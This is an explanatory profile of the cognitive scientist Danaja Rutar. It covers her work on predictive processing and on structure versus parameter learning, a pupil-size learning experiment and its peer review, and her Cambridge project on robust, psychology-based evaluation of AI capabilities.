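# Danaja Rutar: work on predictive processing, human learning and the evaluation of AI

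## Career and the ideas behind the research

Danaja Rutar is a Slovenian cognitive scientist who studies how people build and revise their mental models of the world, and how researchers can find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Since 1 February 2025 she has been a full-time assistant professor at the University of Primorska's Faculty of Mathematics, Natural Sciences and Information Technologies (FAMNIT) in Koper, according to COBISS's *PhD Danaja Rutar*, her entry in Slovenia's national research register. She teaches cognitive psychology in the faculty's Department of Psychology, according to the University of Primorska's *doc. dr. Danaja Rutar*, her page on the faculty's website.

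She no longer works at the University of Cambridge, and her remaining tie to it is an associate fellowship. Some pages still connect her with the university, including the Donders Institute's *Team BabyBRAIN group*, a staff list from her old laboratory in the Netherlands that shows Cambridge beside her name among the alumni.

### From Ljubljana to Nijmegen

Rutar studied psychology at the University of Ljubljana from 2012 to 2016. In those years she wrote short pieces for the Slovenian psychology magazine *Panika*, including one on decision-making between emotion and reason, which are the first entries in her official COBISS bibliography. As a student she also co-wrote a paper on the week-to-week well-being of pupils and teachers. A comparison of what people in Bavaria, Serbia and Slovenia understand by kitsch followed in 2017.

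The subject of her later research first appears in 2017, the year she took a master's degree in Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition at the University of Edinburgh. (Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings.) According to her own list, *Teaching and talks*, she presented a poster that year on whether the brain's probabilistic models count as representations of the world. She returned to that question in a talk in 2019 and a paper in 2022.

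She wrote her doctorate at the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour, part of Radboud University in Nijmegen. An internal grant of €212,000 funded the work. The computer scientist Johan Kwisthout won it in 2017 with Sabine Hunnius, a psychologist who leads the institute's research group on young children, according to his curriculum vitae, Radboud University's *Personal Information*. Their project concerned predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error of those predictions. In his summary of the project, in Radboud University's *Research Interests*, Kwisthout writes that researchers had mostly studied adult brains that already have a model of the world, and had no computational account of how an infant develops one.

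The plan was to address the gap with formal modelling, experiments on infants and developmental robotics. Her publications follow it only in part. Most are theory or modelling, but they also include an experiment that used people's pupil size to measure learning. A 2025 paper with Emma Ward, Hunnius and others sets out a framework for predictive processing in infancy, and no title in her bibliography concerns robots.

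Kwisthout and Hunnius supervised the thesis (*Actual Course Info*, Kwisthout's teaching record at Radboud University). Iris van Rooij co-authored one of the theoretical papers. Rutar also taught in the department. She assisted on a course in computational and formal modelling from 2017 to 2020, and Kwisthout lists her as co-supervisor of 13 bachelor's students in AI. In May 2021 she and Kwisthout ran a week-long workshop, "Developing Models of the World", with the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman and the philosopher Wanja Wiese.

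The thesis is called *I model the world, therefore I am* and runs to 171 pages. Sources disagree on its date. Kwisthout gives her graduation date as 28 February 2022, while COBISS dates the thesis to 2023 and the research register gives the same year for the degree. Her profile at St John's College, Cambridge, *Ms Danaja Rutar*, has a photograph from August 2022 and describes the PhD as recently completed. If she finished the manuscript in 2022 and received the degree in 2023, everything would fit except Kwisthout's date, which may have the wrong year. 2023 is the better date because the two official records agree on it.

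### Cambridge and the RECOG-AI project

From 2022 to July 2023, Rutar was a research associate at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies the nature and effects of AI. She was also a College Research Associate at St John's College and tutored students on the university's master's course in AI ethics and society. At the Centre she belonged to a programme that studies machines, humans and other animals side by side. The programme's page, *Kinds of intelligence*, now lists her as an Associate Fellow.

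She worked there on a project about AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that developers use to compare AI systems. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. This number makes it easy to rank systems, but it doesn't show why a system succeeded or whether it would succeed again on a slightly different task.

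That weakness worried the project's funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In describing a later programme, DARPA (2024) compared current evaluation to giving AI systems quizzes designed for people, and warned that merely rewording a question can change the answer. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden (2024), a colleague of Rutar's at the Centre and a co-author on several of her papers, went further and called the prevailing methods fundamentally inadequate. He wants evaluators to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long experience of assessing intelligence in different species. Neither source is neutral, since DARPA was promoting a new research programme and Burden works on the remedy he recommends. But anyone can check the complaint about rewording by asking a chatbot the same question twice in different words.

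The project, RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence), ran from 2021 to 2023. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary, *RECOG-AI*, divides the work into three packages. The first was an evaluation framework that starts from a capability psychologists have already defined and derives particular tests from it. For example, the researchers translate object permanence, the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight, into a skill such as finding a reward that has disappeared behind an obstacle. They then write several tests of the skill and produce many versions of each test that differ only in superficial details.

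The tests come in many versions to rule out simpler explanations for an agent's success. If the reward always lies behind the nearest wall, an agent could find it just by learning to head for that wall. Moving the walls around would expose this. For the same reason, a total score is not enough. Suppose two agents each pass 50 tests out of 100, half with the reward in view and half with it hidden. If one agent passes every visible case and fails every hidden one, while the other passes half of each, they have the same total but quite different abilities.

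For the second package, the team aimed to reinterpret existing benchmarks in the same terms, so that researchers could learn about capabilities from scores already published. The third was a new benchmark extending the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated 3D world in which artificial agents face tasks modelled on experiments in animal cognition. In her profile for St John's College, Cambridge, Rutar described her part as developing new suites of tasks and validating them on existing AI systems. According to the same profile, seventy years after Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence, researchers were as far as ever from knowing how to assess what AI can do.

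Two senior colleagues shaped this work and co-wrote most of the resulting papers with her. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist, directed the Kinds of Intelligence programme in 2022. Her background is in testing learning and memory in animals, children and adults, with an emphasis on "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", according to her OECD conference biography, *Lucy Cheke*. José Hernández-Orallo came from the study of machine intelligence. His OECD conference biography, *José Hernández-Orallo*, describes him as a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València and a senior research fellow at the Centre. He has since become the Centre's Director of Research, according to his home page, *José Hernández-Orallo*.

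### Koper and the grant on compositional thought

After Cambridge, Rutar gave seminars at McGill University in Montreal and at Birkbeck in London, and spent the autumn of 2024 in a research programme on the mathematics of intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2024 and 2025 she also taught research methods and scientific writing at Sigmund Freud University (see *Teaching and talks*).

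Her post in Koper began on the same day as a three-year grant that she heads (J7-60119 in the COBISS register). The grant runs until 31 January 2028 and is titled "The emergence and nature of compositional thought through predictive processing". A complex thought is compositional if its meaning follows from its parts and the way they are combined. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, without learning the second thought separately. According to its title, the project is to explain in terms of predictive processing how people come to think this way and what such thinking consists of.

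She was already familiar with the subject. In 2023 she published a sole-author article in the Slovenian education journal *Sodobna pedagogika* on how higher cognition might develop through predictive processing, with compositionality among its keywords. The grant-funded work applies the question of her doctorate, where mental models come from, to thoughts with an internal structure.

It is too early to judge what the grant has produced. COBISS lists five research papers that Rutar has co-written since the start of 2025, but links none of them to the grant. Most continue older collaborations. Two, a set of tests for artificial agents and an article on making AI predictable, were written with people connected to the Cambridge project, and the other three have co-authors from her Nijmegen years. The one closest to the grant's theme is probably a conference paper with Erwin de Wolff and Kwisthout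 on the role of structure in statistical learning. The register also lists 1,052 publications under the grant, presumably the total of everything its members have ever published, since a project of this size could not have produced so many in a year.

### Predictive processing and two kinds of learning

Most of this research, apart from the work on AI evaluation, relies on a few ideas about prediction. In the common-sense picture of perception, signals travel inward from the eyes and ears, and the brain assembles them into a scene. Predictive processing adds a large flow of signals in the opposite direction. In the usual version, the brain contains a hierarchy of models, in which higher levels send predictions down to lower levels and the lower levels send back the errors. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, summarises this version in its entry on one predictive processing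 project.

Researchers disagree about how much predictive processing explains. Rutar (2023), writing in *Sodobna pedagogika*, presents it as a theory that promises to account for all of cognition, perception and action with one set of mechanisms, an ambition she traces to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. Neuroscientists often claim less. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a recent review with many contributors, covers only the sensory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight, hearing and the other senses, which is far removed from compositional thought.

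Suppose a friend has always been ten minutes late. You cannot see why, but you have some idea of her habits, so when she agrees to meet at six, you expect her at ten past. Your idea of her habits is like a generative model, which in predictive processing is the internal model of hidden causes that the brain uses to make predictions. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual input. If she arrives at sixteen minutes past six, the error is six minutes.

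You could respond to the error by adjusting your estimate a little. In the simplest form of the calculation,

new estimate = old estimate + weight × prediction error.

If you have met her five times before, with an average delay of ten minutes, the sixth meeting should have a weight of one sixth, and your estimate rises from 10 minutes to 11. After 29 earlier meetings, the weight would be one thirtieth and the estimate would rise only to 10.2. The more evidence you already have, the less a single surprise should change your estimate. This is an example of parameter learning, which Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2023) define in *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning* as the continuous updating of the parameters of a given generative model in the light of new evidence. The structure of the model stays the same while the values of its parameters change.

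Now suppose the friend starts a new job. On some evenings she arrives on time, and on others she is twenty minutes late. Her average delay is still ten minutes, so your estimate is correct as an average but wrong by ten minutes every evening. You could learn to expect a wider spread of delays, but neither that nor adjusting the average would let you predict whether she will be late on a given evening. Your model lacks a variable for her means of transport, since she cycles on some days and takes the bus on others. Once you add it, you can hold a separate expectation for each. Adding the variable is structure learning, a change to the generative model itself.

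A better structure also allows better guesses. Say that the bus and the bicycle are equally likely, that by bicycle she has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by five past six, and that by bus she never does. At five past there is no sign of her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(bus | not here) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

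You can be fairly sure that she took the bus and will walk in at twenty past. You could not have asked the question with the old model.

A model's structure can change in other ways. You might drop the transport variable if she sells the bicycle, or merge two variables if you learn that another friend who is often late rides the same bus. In his summary of a related doctoral project at Radboud University, Kwisthout also mentions making an existing variable depend on a new context, for example when you notice that the bus is late only on Fridays. He adds that the field had no formal framework that covered such operations systematically.

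Parameter learning is much the better understood of the two, because Bayes' rule determines how far to shift a belief once the alternatives have been identified. In the calculation above, somebody had to think of the bus before applying the rule. In their theoretical work, Rutar and her co-authors asked how a mind comes up with a possibility that its model did not contain.

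## Theoretical arguments about how minds learn new concepts

Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, proposed that a mind could learn new concepts by starting with more room for them than it needs and filling that room over time. Active inference is a version of predictive processing that also covers action, and Friston, its best-known advocate, co-wrote the paper. Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, replied that such a mind only appears to gain new concepts and must eventually get stuck.

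### Spare slots

The proposal is called model expansion. In the simulation by Smith and colleagues, an agent sees animals that differ in size, in colour and in whether they have wings or gills. These features combine in eight ways, and each combination is a different animal. A big, grey animal with gills, for example, is a sturgeon. The agent's model has eight slots. A slot in use gives a high probability to the features of one animal, while a spare slot gives every feature nearly the same probability.

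Suppose the agent knows every animal except the sturgeon, and each slot in use gives each of its own animal's features a probability of 0.95. When a sturgeon appears, the closest known animals, such as the minnow, share two of its three features. Their slots therefore give the sighting a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. The spare slot gives it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If all eight slots were equally probable beforehand, the spare one is now the best explanation, so the agent assigns the sighting to it and adjusts its probabilities. After enough sturgeons, the slot predicts their features. In the actual simulation, the agent identified sturgeons without error after about 50 sightings of assorted animals.

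From then on, the slot counts as an "explicit" hypothesis rather than a "latent" one. Rutar and colleagues object that this only changes the label. The model has eight hypotheses both before and after the first sturgeon, so its state space, the full set of hypotheses available to it, is fixed. Only the probabilities have changed, which makes the process a kind of parameter learning.

Smith and colleagues describe their model in much the same way. They call the expansion "effective" because the agent uses more of its state space, which stays the same size. The disagreement is about whether a fixed space could be enough for a human mind.

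### The pigeonhole proof

To show that it could not, Rutar and colleagues first define what it means for a hypothesis to represent a category of things in the world. A hypothesis h represents a category O if h is the most probable hypothesis for every instance o of that category:

R(O, h): for every o in O, h = argmax over h′ of P(h′ | o).

Two things can then go wrong. In category conflation, one hypothesis represents two different categories. Their example is an agent that takes ducks and geese for a single kind of bird, the "guck". In cognitive blindness, no hypothesis represents the category. An agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans has no stable concept for an ostrich, so it may take one for any of the three, depending on the distance and the light.

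The proof shows that whenever the world has more categories than the model has hypotheses, the agent must either be blind to a category or conflate at least two. For example, there might be four categories (ducks, geese, swans and ostriches) and three hypotheses. If no hypothesis represents a category, the agent is blind to that category. If every category has a hypothesis, at least two categories must share one, so the agent conflates them. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, because four pigeons cannot fit in three holes unless at least two share a hole.

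The proof is valid. It assumes for simplicity that an agent never misclassifies a category it represents, but the counting works equally well under a looser definition of "represents", where a hypothesis only has to win for most instances.

The proof does not use Bayes' rule or prediction, and it applies to anything with a limited number of concepts, including a person at any one moment. Rutar and colleagues accept that people conflate categories too, but point out that people later correct the mistake. A child who believes in gucks eventually learns that there are two species, and an explorer who meets an ostrich introduces a new concept for it. The case against fixed models therefore depends heavily on this observation about human learning.

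A fixed model can also recover to some extent. Smith and colleagues combine expansion with model reduction, which frees slots the agent no longer needs so it can reuse them. An agent could give up one distinction to make room for another. Rutar and colleagues leave reduction out of their analysis because, they argue, shrinking a model cannot solve the problem. Shrinking cannot fix the overall shortage of slots, but a cleared slot might still resolve a particular confusion.

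The premise that the world has more categories than the model has slots is harder to assess. The argument for it is based on the many animals, tools, words, songs and faces that a person learns in a lifetime, and on the claim that evolution could not have reserved slots for "neutrino", "blockchain" or "bitcoin". But a spare slot is blank and needs no advance knowledge of what will fill it. The model only needs enough of them, and one with a fixed billion slots would not run out in a human lifetime. Slots can also work in combination, so that 20 yes-or-no variables distinguish more than a million cases. The premise is most plausible for small models with one slot per category, like the one in the simulation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of slots in advance and that a fuller theory must explain how an agent learns the right number.

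Their results also show that agents conflate categories even with enough slots. When the agent had to learn four birds, it failed in two of eight runs, for instance by treating parrots and hawks as one kind of large bird after 2,000 observations. When it had to learn all eight animals from scratch, its average accuracy was 81 per cent. When it met only two animals, it made the opposite error and spread each over two or three slots, and the reduction step never recovered the correct number in 100 runs.

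### Operations that change a model

Rutar and colleagues propose an alternative, "structure learning proper", meaning any change from one generative model to another that Bayesian parameter updating alone cannot explain. They treat the model as a Bayesian network, a set of variables, each with a set of possible values, joined by arrows that show which depends on which. They list ten basic changes, each with an everyday example and a condition that might trigger it.

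| Change | Example | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Add a variable | A child learns that bacteria exist | An observation is new to every existing variable |
| Remove a variable | A child stops believing in Santa Claus | The variable's probability falls below a threshold |
| Merge two variables | Physicists decide that "temperature" and "energy" are the same thing | Both have the same relations with all other variables |
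| Split a variable | Psychologists separate sex from gender | Groups of its values relate differently to other variables |
| Add a causal connection | Students learn that unstable air causes thunder | The connection makes the observations stably and considerably more likely |
| Remove a causal connection | Someone concludes that watering has no effect on the colour of aloe vera | The connection explains too little to justify the added complexity |
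| Add a value | A headmaster learns that a fist bump is a greeting | A new value explains an observation better |
| Remove a value | Someone forgets a wrongly learned word | The value's weight decays to zero |
| Merge two values | A listener decides that two sounds are the same "r" | The two values make almost the same predictions |
| Split a value | A culture adopts the distinction between blue and green | The value covers too much variation |

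(The physics in the third row is loose, since temperature and energy are related but distinct.)

Some of these changes are much easier to specify than others. Merging two values is simple arithmetic: add their probabilities and take the weighted average of their predictions. Say that 30 per cent of the animals in a park are ducks, which never honk, and 10 per cent are geese, which honk on 80 per cent of sightings. Merged into gucks, they make up 40 per cent of the animals and honk on

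(0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.2,

or 20 per cent of sightings. For a split, the authors require only that the two new values would give back the old one if merged. Ducks and geese meet that condition, but so do two equally common birds of which one honks 10 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The rule doesn't tell the agent which pair to choose.

Adding a variable has the same gap. When an observation fits nothing in its model, the agent may learn that something is missing, but not what. Rutar and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the triggers only suggestions and saying that each would need its own research project. They offer no algorithm or simulation. They aimed to state what a theory of structure learning has to explain.

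### Bayesian learning without a fixed limit

Some Bayesian models, called non-parametric, have no preset number of categories. In one common version, a learner who has sorted n observations gives the next one a prior probability of α / (n + α) of belonging to a new category, where α sets how readily the learner creates categories. With α = 1 and nine observations sorted, the probability is one in ten. Because these models can always add another category, the premise of the pigeonhole proof fails.

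Rutar and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, to the best of their knowledge, such methods covered only some of the ten changes and could not discover new variables or add and remove causal connections. Second, the methods assume that people change their models to make future observations as likely as possible, but people may use other criteria, such as how informative an explanation is.

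The first reply has less force against the wider view of Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, another paper co-written by Friston. They treat the entire network as unknown, including the number of hidden variables and the arrows between them. The learner holds a probability for each possible network and revises it as data arrive. They score a model by its evidence, the probability it gives to the data:

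log evidence = accuracy − complexity.

Here accuracy measures how well the learner's revised beliefs fit the data, and complexity measures how far those beliefs differ from the original ones. Every change in the table is then a shift of probability from one network to another. The score also provides a general trigger for change, since a change is worthwhile when it adds more accuracy than complexity.

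There are too many possible networks for a brain to check them all. Three variables can form 25 different networks without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form more than 4 × 10^18. Da Costa and colleagues review methods that search a small fraction of these networks, for example by adding or removing one variable at a time, but leave open which of these methods, if any, a brain might use. They speculate that people consider only a few causal explanations at once.

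The pigeonhole proof therefore rules out models with too few slots but not Bayesian structure learning in general. The second reply is stronger, because only evidence about people can show whether they revise their models when this score indicates they should.

A more recent paper, *Cognitive Flexibility as a Latent Structural Operator for Bayesian State Estimation* (2026), supports the complaint about fixed structures without counting categories. According to the paper, once a system works in a way that a given structure can't describe, no adjustment of parameters will make the structure's predictions consistent again. The friend who sometimes cycles and sometimes takes the bus is a simple example. But the paper's remedy is to switch between structures in a given set when predictions fail, so it too starts with alternatives that are already specified.

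In *Processing Fluency and Predictive Processing*, Servajean and Wiese (2024) ask when a brain should change its model. Processing fluency is the ease with which a mind handles information, such as the words in a sentence. They argue that predictive processing can account for this ease, including the ease a person expects, and that a brain could use it to infer whether it needs a structural change. A natural sign would be a task that stays harder than expected despite practice. They describe how this inference would bring about the change as speculation. The proposal helps explain what triggers a structural change, but a feeling of difficulty wouldn't supply the new concept itself, such as the explorer's concept of an ostrich.

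In another response, *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) accepts the criticism of fixed causal structure. To explain where a new concept might come from, it proposes that the brain builds new causes from ones it already knows and keeps those that prove useful. It describes this process as a Bayesian update of beliefs about causal structure, so one can accept the criticism without giving up the Bayesian framework.

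### Compositional thought

In *Developing higher cognition through predictive processing*, Rutar (2023) also looks to combinations of existing parts. She argues that predictive processing models lack compositionality and generativity (the capacity to produce an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts), both of which higher thought requires.

In predictive processing, a hypothesis describes how likely different patterns of sensory input are, given some hidden cause. This reasonably explains how someone recognises a goose. But Rutar points out that people immediately understand the sentence "Mary loves John because they share core values", without tracing "love" or "values" back to things they have seen or heard together. The theory does not specify what the basic parts of such a thought are or how they combine.

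She takes a more formal version of the argument from the philosopher Daniel Williams, who calls the theory's models only weakly compositional. These models assign values to variables, which gives them the expressive power of propositional logic, where the smallest unit is a whole statement that is either true or false. Predicate logic divides statements into objects, properties and relations, and adds words such as "every" and "some".

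If any of ten animals might chase any other, propositional logic needs 10 × 9 = 90 units to cover every possible chase, because it treats "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" as two separate units. Predicate logic needs ten names and one relation. Adding an eleventh animal takes 20 more units in propositional logic and one more name in predicate logic.

Williams concludes that higher thought needs at least predicate logic. With a finite number of animals, though, propositional logic can state the same facts at greater length. His argument is more convincing as a point about learning, because someone who understands chasing can apply the idea to an animal they have never met.

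The argument is also about the models that predictive processing researchers usually build, and Bayesian learners can use richer ones. Da Costa and colleagues cite an agent that learned simplified Atari games as efficiently as people do. It holds beliefs about small computer programs, which can represent objects and relations. Rutar herself recommends supplementing predictive processing with the language of thought, Jerry Fodor's theory that the mind combines symbols by rules, much as a language does. Rappe, whose Munich thesis extends predictive processing to deliberate thought, also grants that some features of cognition are still hard to explain this way.

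Rutar suggests that an infant's model has a higher level of primitives, the basic operations available before learning begins, and a lower level of concrete hypotheses built from them. Some primitives would be general operations such as "and", "not" and "if … then". Others would be principles specific to one domain. For example, infants of two and a half months already seem to expect that one solid object will not pass through another.

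The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Rutar cites experiments in which eight-month-olds learned the difference between "same" and "different" and five-month-olds did simple addition and subtraction. These results don't show that the operations are primitives, since the infants may have learned them by that age. Rutar presents these operations as ideas about where to look, and notes that, as far as she knows, nobody has yet listed infants' general primitives.

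Structure learning would provide the generativity. In Rutar's version of the example about the friend who is late, the friend explains that she has two puppies that demand attention whenever she is about to leave. You add a hypothesis about the puppies and connect it to her lateness. Rutar suggests that each new and meaningful combination of primitives would correspond to a structural change of this kind. But the example avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is coming up with the missing hypothesis, because the friend supplies it.

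There is also some tension with the 2022 paper. Rutar adopts the cognitive scientist Amy Perfors's distinction between the latent space of everything a mind could build from its primitives and the explicit hypotheses it is using. If the primitives are there from birth, so is the latent space, and learning makes latent hypotheses explicit, much as the simulated agent did with its slots. The main difference is that the agent soon runs out of its eight slots, whereas primitives can combine without limit, so the pigeonhole proof doesn't apply. But then a space fixed in advance is acceptable if it is large enough, which is close to what defenders of Bayesian structure learning believe.

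Rutar also applies her account to education. Setting a clear goal reduces the number of hypotheses a pupil has to consider, and choosing tasks slightly above the pupil's current level leads the pupil to a complex model in manageable steps. Teachers can also use feedback to explain why one strategy works better than another, although Rutar acknowledges that the evidence on feedback is mixed. This advice is sensible, but teachers could reach it without predictive processing. The theory would contribute more if it predicted which sequence of lessons works best, but the article contains no such prediction.

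### Detail and decoupling

On this account, children also learn how specific their predictions should be as they grow up. If you visit a dog shelter expecting a brown Labrador puppy, you learn more from being right than if you expect just a Labrador, but you are also more likely to be wrong. *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features* (Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout, 2022) makes this level of detail part of a theory of mental representation.

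Philosophers disagree about whether the brain's models represent the world the way a map represents a city. The three authors assume they do, and argue that two features of such representations come in degrees. They do not claim that being a representation is itself a matter of degree, a view they attribute to Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio.

The first feature is structural similarity, the extent to which a representation shares the structure of what it represents in a way that can guide action. A map can become more similar to a place by preserving more of the relations between its locations. It can also use finer categories, such as three shades for city size instead of two. But finer detail does not guarantee accuracy. If you predict that a friend will order green jasmine tea and she orders black tea with vanilla, the vaguer prediction "tea" would have been correct.

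The second feature is decoupling, or independence from current sensory input. The retina depends almost entirely on incoming light. The primary visual cortex also responds to signals from elsewhere in the brain, and the network active during daydreaming depends mostly on such signals. The brain can adjust the degree of decoupling by changing how much weight it gives to prediction errors. When you watch someone wave, your brain normally gives little weight to errors about the position of your own arm, so you can follow the movement without copying it. If the weight were too high, you would wave too. The paper offers this as an explanation of echopraxia, the involuntary imitation of other people's movements.

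The case for decoupling is better supported than the case for detail. Rutar and colleagues cite several studies of how brain regions weight prediction errors, but they call the evidence on how the brain regulates detail scarce and rely mainly on one proposal about serotonin receptors. They also suggest testing two groups of artificial agents in a simulated environment, where only one group could adjust both features. They predict that this group would survive longer and reach its goals more often.

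## Experiments on human learning

If parameter learning and structure learning are separate processes in people, they should leave different traces as someone learns. Rutar and colleagues looked for those traces in an experiment published in *PLOS ONE* in 2023. They recruited 33 adults at Radboud University and analysed the results of 30, excluding one who had not followed the instructions and two because of equipment failure.

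### A rule that depends on a tone

Each participant did 400 trials of about nine seconds each. A square or a diamond appeared on a screen, accompanied by a tone on half of the trials. The participant pressed a button to predict whether a striped pattern would tilt left or right. Three seconds later the pattern tilted, which showed whether the prediction was correct. For half of the participants, it tilted right after 80 per cent of squares and left after 80 per cent of diamonds. The other half had the opposite pairing.

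The tone did not affect the rule in the first 200 trials. In the next 200 it reversed the rule, so that a square that had usually meant "right" now usually meant "left" if the tone sounded, while the rule for silent trials stayed the same. The researchers told participants that the rule would change, but not how. Anyone who kept to the old rule would be right on 80 per cent of silent trials and 20 per cent of trials with the tone, an average of 50 per cent, which is chance level. To do better, participants had to interpret the shape according to the tone, and the researchers counted this new dependency as a change of structure.

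They expected accuracy to rise gradually in the first phase, as people adjusted their probabilities a little after each trial. In the second phase, they expected errors to continue until a participant realised that the tone mattered, and accuracy to jump at that "aha" moment.

A button press shows what someone predicted but not how much they learned from the outcome, so the authors also measured pupil size. In constant light, pupils widen when the brain's arousal systems are active, and earlier studies had found larger pupil responses to feedback that carried more new information. The response to the tilted pattern should therefore shrink as participants have less to learn, gradually in the first phase and abruptly in the second.

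To measure how abrupt the learning was, the authors fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's accuracy on trials with the tone:

accuracy on trial x = a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ((x − μ) / σ).

Here a₀ is the starting accuracy, μ is the trial at the middle of the rise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter σ is the spread of the rise, with about two thirds of it falling between μ − σ and μ + σ. If μ is 50, most of the learning falls between trials 45 and 55 when σ is 5, and between trials 10 and 90 when σ is 40. The authors predicted a larger σ in the first phase. They fitted a similar curve to the pupil responses, with an extra parameter for whether the responses grew or shrank.

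### The opposite of the prediction

Participants learned both rules, but σ was larger in the second phase. The accuracy data were about 17,300 times more probable if σ differed between the phases than if it did not, and the pupil data about 930 times more probable (these ratios are Bayes factors). However, people learned more gradually in the phase that was supposed to produce the "aha".

The authors suggest that they had assigned the two kinds of learning to the wrong phases. Participants may have begun by building several models of the task from scratch and switching between them until one worked. This would be structure learning and would look abrupt. In the second phase, they may have reused one of those models and gradually updated its parameters. The authors had tried to give participants a usable starting model by explaining the task and showing pictures of the stimuli beforehand,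 but they now doubt that this worked. They call their account plausible and say that it needs further testing.

The data cannot distinguish the formation of a new model from simpler explanations. One is that the first rule was easy. Another is that participants' beliefs changed gradually. A button press records only which tilt seems more likely, so a change in belief from 49 to 51 per cent can reverse the answer and make accuracy jump.

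Evidence from the first phase could also have slowed people's learning in the second. If the shapes are equally common, a learner who only counts outcomes for each combination of shape and tone sees about 50 squares with the tone in the first phase, 40 followed by a right tilt and 10 by a left tilt. After the reversal, left tilts are four times as common as right ones, but the totals become equal only after another 50 such trials, which is all the second phase contains. People did better than this, presumably because they knew that a change was coming, but the example shows that slow learning in the second phase doesn't require several competing models in the first. Everyone also did the phases in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed.

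The curve is also a problem because it has to climb towards 100 per cent, although even someone who knows the rule perfectly can expect only 80 per cent. It does not fit a participant who quickly reaches 80 per cent and stays there well, and σ then partly reflects this mismatch. The effect may differ between the phases, because participants who stuck to the old rule started at only 20 per cent accuracy on trials with the tone.

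The pupil curve doesn't have this limit, but its results are harder to interpret. On average, pupil responses shrank in the first phase, as expected, but grew in the second. The direction varied a great deal between individuals. Where responses grew, σ measures the spread of an increase, so it cannot show how gradually the information gained from each trial declined. The paper mentions fatigue as a possible cause of the increase, since mental effort widens the pupils.

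They nevertheless conclude that the data show a qualitative difference between parameter learning and structure learning. This conclusion is too strong, because the experiment found a difference between two phases, and they decided which kind of learning each phase contained after seeing the results. If a difference in either direction can count as support for the distinction, the experiment hasn't tested it. They propose a better test in which people first practise with all the stimuli. One variable would then be left out of the first phase and brought back in the second, so that people would have to extend their model.

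### What changed in peer review

The two reviewers, Karl Friston and Lancelot Da Costa, signed their reports, which appear in PLOS ONE's *Peer Review History*. Both work on the Bayesian accounts of structure learning that Rutar's theoretical papers dispute.

Friston called the use of pupil size as a measure of prediction error "unfounded and misguided". He argued that most of the evidence linked pupil size to precision, the confidence that the brain places in a prediction error. He recommended tracking learning through behaviour and then asking what the pupil responses reflected. He also doubted that the task could produce "aha" moments. He suggested that people might change their models in both phases and simply take longer to find the more complicated one. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the authors' own.

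Da Costa objected to the claim that predictive processing had no mechanism for building new models. He cited Bayesian inference over spaces of models, as well as model expansion and reduction. He asked whether the experiment favoured any of these, but added that he was not qualified to judge whether the experiment was sound.

The revisions mostly changed the framing. The first draft, *Differentiating Bayesian model updating and model revision* (Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues, 2022), treated pupil size as a stand-in for prediction error, while the published article links it to information gain. "Model updating" and "model revision" became "parameter learning" and "structure learning", and the introduction now describes the methods that Da Costa listed. Rutar and colleagues also explain why the task goes beyond an ordinary rule reversal, and report that pupil responses tended to mirror accuracy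 when the trials were grouped into blocks of 25.

The task and the main result stayed the same. The authors did not estimate the trial at which each person switched models, as Friston had suggested, or say which existing theory the results supported. Both reviewers were satisfied, and Da Costa particularly liked the new terms. But the new terms don't resolve Friston's doubt about the "aha" moments, and the results support it, since people learned more slowly in the phase designed to produce those moments.

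The published article is less informative than the draft about the analysis of accuracy curves, which produced the Bayes factor of 17,300. In the draft, the authors label this analysis exploratory and say they added it after the pupil results surprised them. The published article drops the label and presents it as a main analysis, so readers of the article alone would not know that it was added later. The change does little to make the authors look better, since their prediction failed in both analyses, and Friston had recommended putting behaviour first.

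### What pupil size measures

*Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* (Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2026) tested a proposal by the neuroscientist Alexandre Zénon that pupils widen in proportion to information gain, the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. Rutar is the third of the paper's four authors.

To calculate it, they used an ideal learner, a model that counts how often each event has occurred and turns the counts into probabilities. If p is the probability of an event before an observation and p′ the probability afterwards, then

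information gain = Σ p′ × log₂(p′ / p),

summed over all possible events. The authors distinguish this from surprise, which is −log₂ p for the event that occurred.

In the task with squares and diamonds, there are four possible pairs of shape and tilt. The ideal learner starts with a count of one for each, so every pair has a probability of 0.25. The first pair shown has 2 bits of surprise, raises that pair's probability to 0.4 and provides about 0.08 bits of information. After 100 typical trials, one of the rare pairs has more surprise, about 3.2 bits, but provides about 0.0005 bits of information. By then the learner's estimates already account for rare pairs, so another one barely changes them.

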